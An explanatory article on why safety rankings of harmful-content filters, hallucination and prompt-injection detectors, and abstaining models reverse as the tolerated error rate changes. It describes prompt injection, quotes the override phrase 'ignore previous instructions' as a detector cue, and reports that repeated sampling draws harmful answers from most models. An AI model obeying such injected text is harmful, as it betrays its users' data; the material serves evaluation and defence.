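# Why safety rankings of AI systems flip when the tolerated error rate changes

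## Error rates, thresholds and what a safety ranking compares

A safety ranking orders AI systems by how well they prevent or avoid some harm. A filter may rank high because it stops many dangerous messages, and a chatbot because it seldom states falsehoods. Every such measurement depends on a choice made beforehand about how much error of a certain kind to tolerate. If that choice changes, two systems can trade places even though neither has changed. This change of order is called a reversal.

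In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured a clear case at Apple. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, to label messages as safe or unsafe, then ran it both with and without writing out its reasoning before giving the label. The table gives their results on AegisSafetyTest, a set of user prompts with known labels. Each row is for a different maximum rate of false alarms, the share of harmless prompts that the model wrongly flags.

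| False alarms allowed | Unsafe prompts caught without reasoning | Unsafe prompts caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| 3% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| 5% | 61.6% | 73.7% |

An operator who tolerates one false alarm per hundred harmless prompts catches more than twice as many harmful prompts with reasoning off as with it on, but one who tolerates five per hundred does better with reasoning on. All three rows use the same prompts and correct labels.

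Chegini and colleagues used nine safety datasets, and AegisSafetyTest is one of only two on which the order reverses between the 1% and the 5% limit. On the other seven, the version without reasoning leads at both limits.

### From a score to a decision

Most detectors of harmful content produce a score and then a verdict. In the Apple experiment, the score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Unsafe" rather than "Safe" when it states its label. Somebody then has to choose a threshold. The filter blocks whatever scores above it and lets the rest through. Medical laboratories do the same with blood tests. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* describes the decision threshold as a value of the measured substance, fixed in advance, above which the patient's care needs a critical decision. The number of sick people the test finds and the number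 of healthy people it clears both depend on that value.

Suppose two detectors, A and B, give ten messages the following invented scores.

| Message | Truth | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 6 | harmful | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.45 | 0.50 |
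| 8 | harmful | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.80, A flags messages 1, 2 and 3. All three are harmful, so they are true positives. A flags no harmless messages, so it has no false positives. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, here three out of five, or 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here zero out of five. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 makes A also flag messages 4, 5 and 6, which raises its TPR to 80% and its FPR to 40%.

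Each of these pairs of rates is an operating point, and a single system's operating points can lie far apart. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Apple filter with reasoning caught 86.6% of the unsafe prompts in AegisSafetyTest and wrongly flagged 11.0% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold until the FPR fell to 1% reduced the share of unsafe prompts it caught to 22.4%, as shown in the table above.

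The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the operating point at every threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. A perfect detector's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top, while the curve for random guessing follows the diagonal.

A and B have very different curves. An operator who tolerates no false alarms must set B's threshold above 0.97, because B gives that score to message 4, a harmless message that might be a programmer asking how to kill a child process. B then catches nothing, while A catches three of the five harmful messages. If the operator accepts one false alarm among the five harmless messages, B catches all five harmful ones and A still catches three.

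Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, the AUC. This equals the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With five messages of each kind, there are 25 such pairs. A and B each order 20 of them correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.80. Yet A's TPR is 60 points higher when the operator allows no false alarms, and B's is 40 points higher when the operator allows them on one in five harmless messages.

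Medical statisticians faced this problem long before chatbots had safety filters. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* cites two measures taken from heart tracings, both with an AUC of 0.74, where one may do better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. The paper argues that comparing AUCs makes sense only if the curves do not intersect, and recommends measuring the area over the range of error rates that users would accept. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, which covers bowel scans, objects that most of the thresholds included in the average never occur in clinical practice. It also sees little use in interpreting AUC as the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of patients, one with the disease and one without, since "patients do not attend outpatient clinics in pairs".

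The same paper reports a reasonable defense of AUC. A comparison at a single threshold can also mislead, especially when the curves cross, and an average does not depend on which threshold the tester picked. This is a good argument when nobody knows where the system will operate, but a much weaker one once an operator has a limit in mind. On AegisSafetyTest, the Apple filter has an AUC of 0.935 without reasoning and 0.926 with it, a gap of less than one point. Nobody could guess from those figures that the versions differ by 31 points at the 1% limit.

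### Four kinds of tolerated error

The tolerated error rate is the largest rate of a given kind of error that a user, laboratory or regulator will accept. The tolerated errors are false alarms only when the system is a detector, and the meaning of "safer" depends on the kind of error.

One detector is safer than another if it catches more harmful cases within the permitted false positive rate. Without that limit, a filter that blocks every message would rank as safest, because it misses nothing. Chegini and colleagues point out that a filter that flags 10% of harmless queries degrades the service for millions of users, and that operators often need to keep that rate below 1%.

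A model that answers questions can also err by stating something false when it could have said that it did not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined only 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Someone who does not mind wrong answers would rank o4-mini first by two percentage points, but someone who accepts wrong answers on at most half of the questions has to choose gpt-5-thinking-mini. Here, the safer model makes fewer false statements for a similar number of correct ones. Researchers often count errors only among the questions that a model chose to answer, a measure called selective risk. These figures give only one operating point per model, so they don't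 show how o4-mini would do if its users could make it decline half of the questions as well.

The third kind of tolerance is a number of attempts. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply when the request is repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models without any trick to get around the models' safety training. When each model gave a single answer, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (a model from Alibaba) each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers switched on the randomness and drew 10,000 answers to every request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%. The safer model is the one that gives harmful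 answers to fewer requests within the attempt budget, the number of tries that a test grants to a model or to an attacker. Testers of coding models count in a similar way when they report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, although in their case success is the desired outcome.

For agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, the tolerated error is a failure rate, but people normally state it as the success rate they require. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it tests new models, reports each agent's time horizons at 50% and 80% success. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with that probability. Requiring 80% success means tolerating failure on one task in five.

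"Safer" has two opposite meanings here. To a company that wants to hand work to an agent, a safer agent is one that can take on longer tasks at the reliability the company needs. To an evaluator worried about what an agent might do unsupervised, a long horizon is a sign of risk. METR tends to prioritize measurements that help assess that risk.

Users can also need higher reliability than testers have measured. METR (2026) estimates that some tasks require a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. It does not report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects the horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. But a similar trend over the years does not show which of two particular agents would rank higher at 99%.

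### Two curves and the place where one reads them

In all four cases, each system has a curve or distribution of errors, and ranking the systems means comparing them at one point on it. If one system's curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere (dominance), the order is the same at every point, but if the curves cross, the order depends on which point is chosen.

The curve is the ROC curve for detectors and the success rate plotted against task length for agents. One agent's success rate may be almost 100% on short tasks and then fall steeply as tasks get longer, while another's starts lower and declines slowly. The first agent can then have the longer horizon at an 80% success rate and the second at 50%.

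When an attacker can try repeatedly, a model's safety depends on how its risk is spread over requests. One model might comply half the time with two harmful requests out of a hundred and never with the other 98, while a second complies with each of the hundred once in a thousand tries. If an attacker tries each request once, the first model gives one harmful answer on average and the second gives a tenth of one. If the attacker tries each request ten thousand times, the first model complies with only two of the requests, but the second complies at least once with practically all of them.

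Curves often don't cross. Among the five models that Angell and colleagues tested, Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave harmful answers to the fewest requests both with one answer per request (0.3%) and with 10,000 (17.9%). Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to the most both times, at 16.6% and 99.5%. The only change in the order of the five was that the two models tied at one answer were no longer tied at 10,000.

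### What one number certifies

A certificate usually states one number at one threshold. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, is a careful example in its rules for logging in by face or fingerprint. It requires a false match rate, the probability that the system accepts an impostor, of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. It also requires a fixed threshold and recommends that the system reject fewer than 5% of rightful users. The limit on false rejections is much looser because a rejected rightful user can usually try again or log in another way.

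NIST also limits the number of attempts. The system may allow five failures in a row, or ten if it also checks for fakes such as photographs. After that it must impose a delay before each further try, and it must stop after 50 failures, or 100 with the check for fakes. At one false match in 10,000, an impostor who makes no effort to imitate the user has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting in with five tries, and at most 1 in 200 with fifty. The rules therefore fix both the threshold and the number of attempts. But a bank that wants one false match in a million still can't use them to choose between two certified scanners, because the scanner that ranks higher at one in 10,000 may not rank higher at one in a million.

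Article 15 of the EU AI Act is much less specific, requiring "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk AI systems. It will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category of system. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. The article specifies no metric or figure, but directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Suppose that two providers sold the two versions of the Apple filter under a rule of this kind. One could truthfully declare that its product catches 53.4% of unsafe prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, and the other that its product catches 73.7% at a 5% rate. A buyer who saw only the 53.4% and 73.7% figures would pick the second product, which catches 22.4% of unsafe prompts when false alarms are limited to 1%.

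Keeping the threshold fixed does not fix the operating point either, because the scores can shift. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that look for signs of harmful content in a language model's internal activity. The developer updates the model but leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged. The paper counts the probe as damaged if its false positives at least double (it blocks too much) or fall to half or less (it lets too much through). A certificate for such a probe would therefore have to give both error rates and the model version the tester used to measure them.

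## Detectors of harmful content when the false-alarm limit changes

An operator choosing between two filters needs to know the false-alarm limit only if the filters' ROC curves cross. If one filter's curve is on or above the other's everywhere, that filter is at least as good at every limit.

### When one filter wins at every limit

The dominant filter is also at least as good a choice when an operator, instead of setting a false-alarm limit, assigns one penalty to each missed harmful message and another to each false alarm, and wants the lowest total. For any threshold on the weaker filter, the dominant filter has a threshold with the same FPR and at least the same TPR. At that threshold, it raises no more false alarms and misses no more harmful messages, so its total penalty is no higher. This holds for any pair of penalties and any share of harmful messages in the traffic.

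Statisticians worked out a more general version in the 1950s. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" for any procedure whose result depends, partly by chance, on an unknown state of the world. For a filter, the result is the score and the unknown state is whether the message is harmful. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets people attain every combination of expected losses that the other allows. Blackwell compared this relation with sufficiency. An experiment is sufficient for another if someone who sees only its result can imitate the other by adding random noise. For example, suppose a copy of a filter replaces one score in ten with a random number. Anyone who has the original can produce the copy's scores, but nobody can recover the original's scores from the copy.

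Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and that the converse holds when the world has only two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he added that in the two-state case all the methods of comparison he studied agree and can be described in terms of errors of the first and second kinds, which for a filter are false alarms and misses. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) gives the modern form of the theorem, which is that one experiment has a higher value than another in all statistical decision problems if and only if the second is a noisy version of the first.

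Since an ROC curve plots these two errors, it contains all the information that Blackwell's comparison needs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) describes the curve as equivalent to the Blackwell measure, which is the distribution of the probabilities that an observer who started from even odds would hold after seeing the result. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026), an economic theory paper, proves that ROC dominance implies Blackwell dominance when there are two hypotheses. However, Blackwell's decision maker may use the result in any way, including at random, while the operator of a filter normally just moves a threshold. The two orderings therefore match exactly only after one fills in any dents in the curves, using a method described below.

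Two filters built on different models are unlikely to be noisy copies of each other, so neither is likely to dominate. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives a practical reason to expect curves to cross. Developers improve a classifier in small steps, so they mostly compare classifiers with similar curves, and one of two similar curves seldom lies entirely above the other. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues, who ran a variety of classifiers on ten datasets and found a classifier that dominated all the others on only one dataset.

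### Where two curves cross

The binormal model, a standard choice, shows where a crossing falls. It assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful messages follow two normal distributions. We choose units so that harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we call the mean of harmful scores μ and their standard deviation σ. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

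A filter with threshold t flags a harmless message with probability 1 − Φ(t), which equals Φ(−t). This is the FPR, so t = −Φ⁻¹(FPR). The filter flags a harmful message with probability Φ((μ − t)/σ). Putting the expression for t into this formula gives

TPR = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(FPR)), where a = μ/σ and b = 1/σ.

So a says how far the harmful scores sit above the harmless average, in units of their own spread, and b compares the spread of harmless scores with that of harmful ones. Two filters have equal TPR where a₁ + b₁·Φ⁻¹(FPR) = a₂ + b₂·Φ⁻¹(FPR), which means

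Φ⁻¹(FPR) = −(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂).

If both filters have the same b, the one with the larger a has the higher detection rate at every FPR. If their b's differ, the curves always cross, but the crossing may be at an FPR that doesn't matter in practice. For example, if one filter has a b of 1.1 and an a larger by 1 than that of a filter with a b of 1.0, their curves cross at Φ⁻¹(FPR) = −10, an FPR too small to ever observe.

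In another invented example, filter A has a = 2.2 and b = 1.5, and filter B has a = 1.5 and b = 0.8. Their ROC curves cross where Φ⁻¹(FPR) = −0.7/0.7 = −1, which is an FPR of 15.9%.

| False alarms allowed | Harmful messages A catches | Harmful messages B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 17% |
| 1% | 10% | 36% |
| 5% | 39% | 57% |
| 10% | 61% | 68% |
| 15.9% | 76% | 76% |
| 30% | 92% | 86% |

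In this model the AUC is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)), which is 0.889 for A and 0.879 for B. Anyone ranking by AUC would pick A, but at a 1% false-alarm limit A catches 10% of harmful messages and B catches 36%.

The ranking flips because B's scores for harmful messages are more spread out than A's. A's scores average 1.47 with a standard deviation of 0.67, while B's average 1.88 with a standard deviation of 1.25. Both filters need a threshold of 2.33 to keep false alarms at 1%. That threshold is 1.3 standard deviations above A's average, so A misses nearly all the harmful messages. It is only about a third of a standard deviation above B's average, so B catches many of them. At a loose limit, B's wider spread becomes a disadvantage because it leaves some harmful messages with scores too low to catch.

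Real scores may not follow bell curves, and even this model gives odd results at extreme scores. *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020) shows that an ROC curve is concave throughout exactly when a higher score is always stronger evidence of belonging to the higher-scoring class. Binormal curves with b other than 1 are not concave throughout. A's highest scores come mostly from harmless messages, and at FPRs below about five in a million, A does worse than random guessing.

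### The dispute over AUC

A's higher AUC comes from the part of the curve that the operator doesn't use. B leads by about 12 percentage points on average over the lowest 16% of false positive rates, but A leads by about 3.4 points over the other 84%, which is enough to outweigh B's lead. Results below a 1% FPR can change the AUC by at most 0.01, because that region is one hundredth of the plot's width. If a filter went from catching nothing there to catching everything, its AUC would rise from, say, 0.88 to 0.89.

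That objection is old and widely accepted. Hand raised a different one, which applies even when the curves don't cross. Suppose again that each miss and each false alarm causes a loss. For each ratio of the two losses, some threshold minimizes the total loss. An operator who is unsure of the ratio can reasonably average this minimum loss over the plausible ratios, weighting the likelier ones more heavily. Hand showed that AUC amounts to such an average. If π₀ and π₁ are the two classes' shares of the data, the average loss is 2π₀π₁(1 − AUC).

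The weights in this average depend on how the detector's own scores are distributed, so two detectors with differently distributed scores get different weights. One might in effect be judged mainly on cases where a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, and another on cases where the two are about equally bad. This is a flaw because how bad a false alarm is depends on the problem, not on which detector raised it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, and then comparing the numbers.

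Hand's replacement, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every detector. The relative cost c runs from 0, where only one kind of error matters, to 1, where only the other does. By default, Hand weights c by a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at equal costs and falls smoothly to zero at both ends. H is 1 minus the ratio of the detector's average loss to that of a useless classifier, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Hand admits that this choice of distribution is arbitrary and recommends that researchers who know more about their costs use their own weights as well.

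Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that the operator always picks the best threshold for the given costs. They consider this too optimistic because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They instead pick a case at random from the data, use its score as the threshold, and treat all cost ratios as equally likely. With both classes weighted equally, the expected loss is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4. The weights on costs no longer depend on the detector, and a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss.

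They also showed that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, a plot of a classifier's lowest loss against the relative importance of the two errors. H uses the hump instead of equal weights, and it depends on how common each class is. Flach and colleagues see no stronger case for either choice than for the original, while Hand considers the dependence on class shares necessary because actual losses depend on them too.

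Hand's critique holds if operators set thresholds well, while the reply defends AUC by assuming that they set them more or less at random. Neither assumption describes a company that has decided to allow one false alarm in a hundred. Switching to H would not help that company here either, even though H summarizes the curve coherently. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, H is about 0.51 for A and 0.47 for B, so it ranks the wrong filter first by a wider margin than AUC does. If only one message in twenty is harmful, H ranks B first, because false alarms then count for more in the total.

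A more direct fix is partial AUC, which averages TPR only over a chosen range of false positive rates. The method dates back at least to work by McClish in 1989. For false positive rates from 0 to 10%, A's average TPR is about 36% and B's is about 54%, so B ranks higher by partial AUC.

Thorat and Caines (2025) use a two-way version in *DACTYL*, which also leaves out the part of the curve where the TPR is too low to be useful. They study detectors of AI-written text, where a false alarm can mean accusing an honest student. They report that several universities declined to use a commercial detector because of its false positives. They chose the two-way measure because it gives far less optimistic results than plain AUC and shows differences between classifiers more clearly.

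Their results also show that a ranking based on any measure from one test set, including the area under a curve, may not hold on new data. They trained one classifier with the standard method and another by directly optimizing how well it ranks AI-written texts above human ones. The standard classifier did slightly better on their own test set. On student essays from other sources, the lowest FPR they could get from it was 91.4%, at a TPR of 85.7%, while the other classifier reached an FPR of 0.66% at a TPR of 84.2%. This change of order came from new data, so it is not a reversal in the sense used here.

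Many security researchers skip the averaging and report the TPR at one low FPR. The practice spread from privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) studied attacks that try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Attacks that looked strong by average accuracy could fail to identify a single record at realistic thresholds. The paper therefore recommended reporting the TPR at very low FPRs, for example below 0.1%, and many other researchers adopted this.

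### Getting more from two filters than from either

An operator with two crossing filters can use both. Of the two filters that scored ten messages in the opening section, the first caught 60% of the harmful messages with no false alarms, and the second caught all of them with an FPR of 20%. Suppose the operator accepts an FPR of 10%. Sending each message to one of the two filters at random, with equal chances, gives an average FPR of 10% and an average TPR of 80%. Within the same limit, the first filter alone catches 60%, and the second would catch 50% if it ran on a random half of the messages and let the rest through.

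Randomly mixing two operating points can achieve any point on the straight line between them on the ROC plot. Drawing these lines across the tops of all the available curves gives the ROC convex hull, the best performance that thresholds and random mixing can achieve together. For the ten-message filters, each with an AUC of 0.80, the area under the joint hull is 0.96. Mixing also improves a single filter whose curve has a dent. Hand points out that a threshold inside the dent is never the best choice, however the two kinds of error are weighted, because mixing the thresholds on either side of it does better.

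The gain from random mixing is often much smaller. For the binormal filters A and B, the best mixture at their crossing point sends 54% of messages to A, set to an FPR of 19.6%, and the rest to B, set to 11.5%. It catches 76.7% of harmful messages, compared with 75.8% for either filter alone. At a 1% FPR limit, mixing in A gains nothing. Random mixing also keeps the FPR within the limit only on average, and it can give different verdicts on the same message, so a sender who can try again may get a blocked message through.

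Combining the two filters' scores uses information from both about each message, which a coin flip between them does not. This remedy worked best in the Apple experiments.

### Why reasoning costs a filter recall

Chegini and colleagues tested eleven models, including the filter described in the opening section. The five standard models were Llama-3 in two sizes and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in three. The three models built to reason before answering were QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The three with extra training for detection were the Llama-3-8B safety filter and two sizes of Lynx, a Llama-based detector of hallucinations. The researchers prompted the standard models either to write out their reasoning or to answer directly. To turn off reasoning in the models built for it, they started the answers with an empty reasoning section.

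The safety tests use four datasets, including ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, to check whether detectors flag unsafe user prompts, and five, including HarmBench and BeaverTails, to check whether they flag unsafe model responses. The hallucination tests come from HaluBench, a collection of six datasets. Each item has a question, a source document and an answer, and the detector must flag answers that the document doesn't support. A false alarm here means flagging a faithful answer, which typically makes a system waste time regenerating it.

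The table gives averages weighted by dataset size. In each cell, the figure without reasoning comes first and the figure with reasoning second.

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3-8B, safety | 76.9% / 80.6% | 0.884 / 0.855 | 40.0% / 13.8% | 62.6% / 46.0% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% / 80.6% | 0.872 / 0.858 | 31.7% / 8.1% | 59.1% / 40.2% |
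| DeepSeek-R1, safety | 81.9% / 80.2% | 0.894 / 0.880 | 39.9% / 22.3% | 63.4% / 54.9% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9% / 83.0% | 0.843 / 0.876 | 46.5% / 35.4% | 59.0% / 60.5% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4% / 85.8% | 0.889 / 0.921 | 51.8% / 39.2% | 65.6% / 69.1% |

The paper's main claim is that reasoning improves accuracy but lowers recall at a 1% false-alarm limit. Average recall at that limit was higher without reasoning in all 19 pairings of a model with a task. Reasoning did not always improve accuracy, however. For example, it lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on safety.

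As the false-alarm limit rises, the average results with and without reasoning cross in hallucination detection, but they mostly don't on the safety tests within the limits the paper reports. This difference is not visible in the headline finding. In hallucination detection, reasoning is ahead for eight of the ten models by a 15% limit and usually has the higher AUC, so an operator who chose by AUC would turn reasoning on and lose recall at 1%. On the safety tests, the trained Llama filter does better without reasoning at 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 5%, and its AUC is also higher without reasoning. Its accuracy is higher with reasoning, but accuracy depends on the threshold used.

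On OpenAI's moderation set, the trained filter's accuracy is 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without. Yet without reasoning it has a higher AUC (0.950 against 0.921) and catches more unsafe messages at every reported false-alarm limit. It separates safe from unsafe messages better, but the default threshold of 0.5 is badly placed for it. A developer who looked only at accuracy would turn reasoning on to fix a problem that moving the threshold could have fixed. On individual safety datasets, the ranking can still change with the false-alarm limit. This happens on AegisSafetyTest and on the responses in WildGuardTest, where recall at the 1% limit is 21.2% without reasoning and 6.1% with it, but at the 5% limit is 37.4% without and 45.2% with.

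Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to overconfidence. With reasoning on, most of the trained filter's scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for messages it gets wrong. Without reasoning, its scores are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and it is less certain when it makes mistakes. The researchers also cut the reasoning short after each token (a word or piece of a word) and measured the probability the filter gave to "Unsafe". For one harmless message from ToxicChat, this probability rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Averaged over all false alarms, it rose steadily toward 100%.

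This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. A message counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 0.5, so some of the rise comes from selecting messages with high final scores. The score distributions for all messages are better evidence because they don't depend on that selection.

An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching them toward 0 and 1 while keeping that order would not change any operating point. A detector does worse when some harmless messages score as high as the most clearly harmful ones. No threshold can then remove these false alarms without losing the correct detections around them.

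That account also fits the exceptions. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flags only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold. Because it makes few confident mistakes, a strict limit hurts it less. At a 1% limit, it catches 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. The trained safety filter shows the opposite pattern on XSTest, a set designed to expose exaggerated caution. With reasoning, it wrongly flags 17.9% of the safe cases at the default threshold, and its recall at a 1% limit is zero, compared with 78.2% without reasoning.

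The researchers tried several ways around the problem:

- They asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, in place of reading the probability of the label. On the safety tests this made things worse overall. Average recall at 1% was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, while label probabilities under the same prompts gave 30.6% and 16.8%. The two kinds of score ranked messages similarly, but stated confidence comes in coarse steps, so many messages share a score and no threshold gives exactly the FPR the operator wants.
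- They told the models to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain. With reasoning on, this raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Leaving reasoning off was still better overall.
- They averaged the scores from the two modes with equal weight. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B then caught 79.2% at 1%, more than in either mode alone.

The paper describes the averaged score as consistently matching or beating the better mode, which is true of the QwQ-32B hallucination results it highlights but not of all its results. In the safety tests, the averaged score had the best recall at a 1% false-alarm rate for three of the five standard models. For Qwen2.5-32B, its recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% for the model without reasoning. Averaging is a good default for an operator who doesn't know which mode will do better, but it requires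 running the model in both modes on every message.

All of these are open models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers kept the prompts fixed, so the exact figures probably won't apply to newer filters. The mechanism could still apply wherever a model's reasoning makes it certain that a harmless message is harmful.

### Detectors of prompt injection

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared a wider range of detectors on a different threat. A prompt injection is text that tries to override an AI application's instructions, such as a hidden line on a web page telling the model to ignore its earlier orders and send out private data. They trained their detectors on 694 prompts and repeated the training with three random splits of the data. They then tested the detectors on three outside collections and did not use those results to make any choices.

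The simplest detector counts words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones. The most complex detectors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are neural networks that use context. Hybrids fall in between. One hybrid uses a model of meaning when that model's confidence is high and passes uncertain prompts to a fallback detector.

In the study, the best detectors by threshold-free measures such as AUC were not always the best at low false positive rates. The table shows two pairs, with results averaged over the three splits. The broad test set combines 384 harmful requests with 384 ordinary instructions. The hard test set has 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore" or "system".

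| Test set and detector | AUC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR | Caught at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: word counts | 0.673 | 11.1% | 27.8% | 40.1% |
| Broad: hybrid with fallback | 0.784 | 0.0% | 22.7% | 50.4% |
| Hard: word counts | 0.923 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| Hard: DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |

Akinrele and Gowda highlight the hard set, where word counting has the higher AUC and does better at the 10% limit, but DeBERTa does better at 1%. This example is unreliable because DeBERTa's recall varied with the training split, with a standard deviation of 19 points at the 1% limit and 38 points at 10%. A 1% limit on 339 harmless prompts also allows only three false alarms, so a few odd prompts can decide the result.

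The broad set provides stronger evidence. The hybrid caught nothing at the 1% limit on any of the three splits, yet it led word counting by 10 points at the 10% limit, where both standard deviations were under 2.5 points. A likely cause is how the hybrid combines two detectors. Their scores may not be comparable, and a harmless prompt that one detector scores very high can rank above nearly every attack.

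Macro-F1, another common measure, also ranked the detectors differently than the low false-alarm limits did. It balances missed attacks against false alarms and gives both classes equal weight, and the researchers set each detector's working threshold to maximize it. On the broad set, DeBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.753, slightly above the 0.750 of a hybrid that adds hand-written rules to RoBERTa. The rules look for signs of an attack, such as "ignore previous instructions" or text posing as a system message. At a 1% limit, the RoBERTa hybrid caught 45.6% of the harmful requests and DeBERTa 33.7%. The hybrid also had a slightly higher AUC, so an operator with a 1% limit would have chosen the better detector by using AUC but not by using macro-F1.

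The paper suggests that poor calibration largely explains the failures at strict limits. A detector is well calibrated if, among the prompts that it scores at 0.9, about 90% are attacks. The paper acknowledges that it did not test this explanation. Poor calibration can't be the whole explanation, because the usual repair for neural networks, temperature scaling, makes all the scores more or less extreme without changing their order. Recall at a fixed FPR, which the paper reads off the ROC curve, would so stay exactly the same. Better calibration could still help an operator carry a threshold over to new traffic.

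LLM Guard's prompt injection scanner, a ready-made product tested without retraining, caught 33.3% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm limit on the third collection, which has nearly 4,000 prompts and leaves out the deliberately misleading harmless ones. That was more than the detectors it was compared with. On the hard set, it caught 0.3% at the same limit. An operator whose users often write "ignore the previous paragraph" for innocent reasons would therefore need to measure the 5% false-alarm rate on prompts from those users.

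## Models that may decline to answer

A filter has to either block a message or let it through, but a model that answers questions can also decline to answer. In selective prediction, the system attaches a confidence score to each answer and gives the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it declines or passes the question to a person. The score may be a number that the model writes after its answer, or one that the developer computes from the probabilities of the words in the answer.

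### Coverage and selective risk

Let s(x) be the confidence in the answer to question x, and τ the threshold. Two quantities describe the system at that threshold:

coverage(τ) = P(s(x) ≥ τ)

selective risk(τ) = P(answer is wrong, given that s(x) ≥ τ)

If a model answers k of the N questions on a test and gets e of those k wrong, its coverage is k/N and its selective risk is e/k. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes, and a lower curve is better. At full coverage, the selective risk is the model's error rate.

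The curve depends on how many answers the model gets right and on how well its confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Two models' curves can cross when one gets more answers right but the other's confidence separates right from wrong better. Suppose model X gets seven of ten questions right, and its three mistakes rank second, eighth and ninth among its answers in order of confidence. Model Y gets only five right, but they are the five it is most confident about.

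| Questions answered | X: wrong answers | X: selective risk | Y: wrong answers | Y: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 5 | 50% |

Someone who needs only five answers should use Y, and someone who needs eight should use X.

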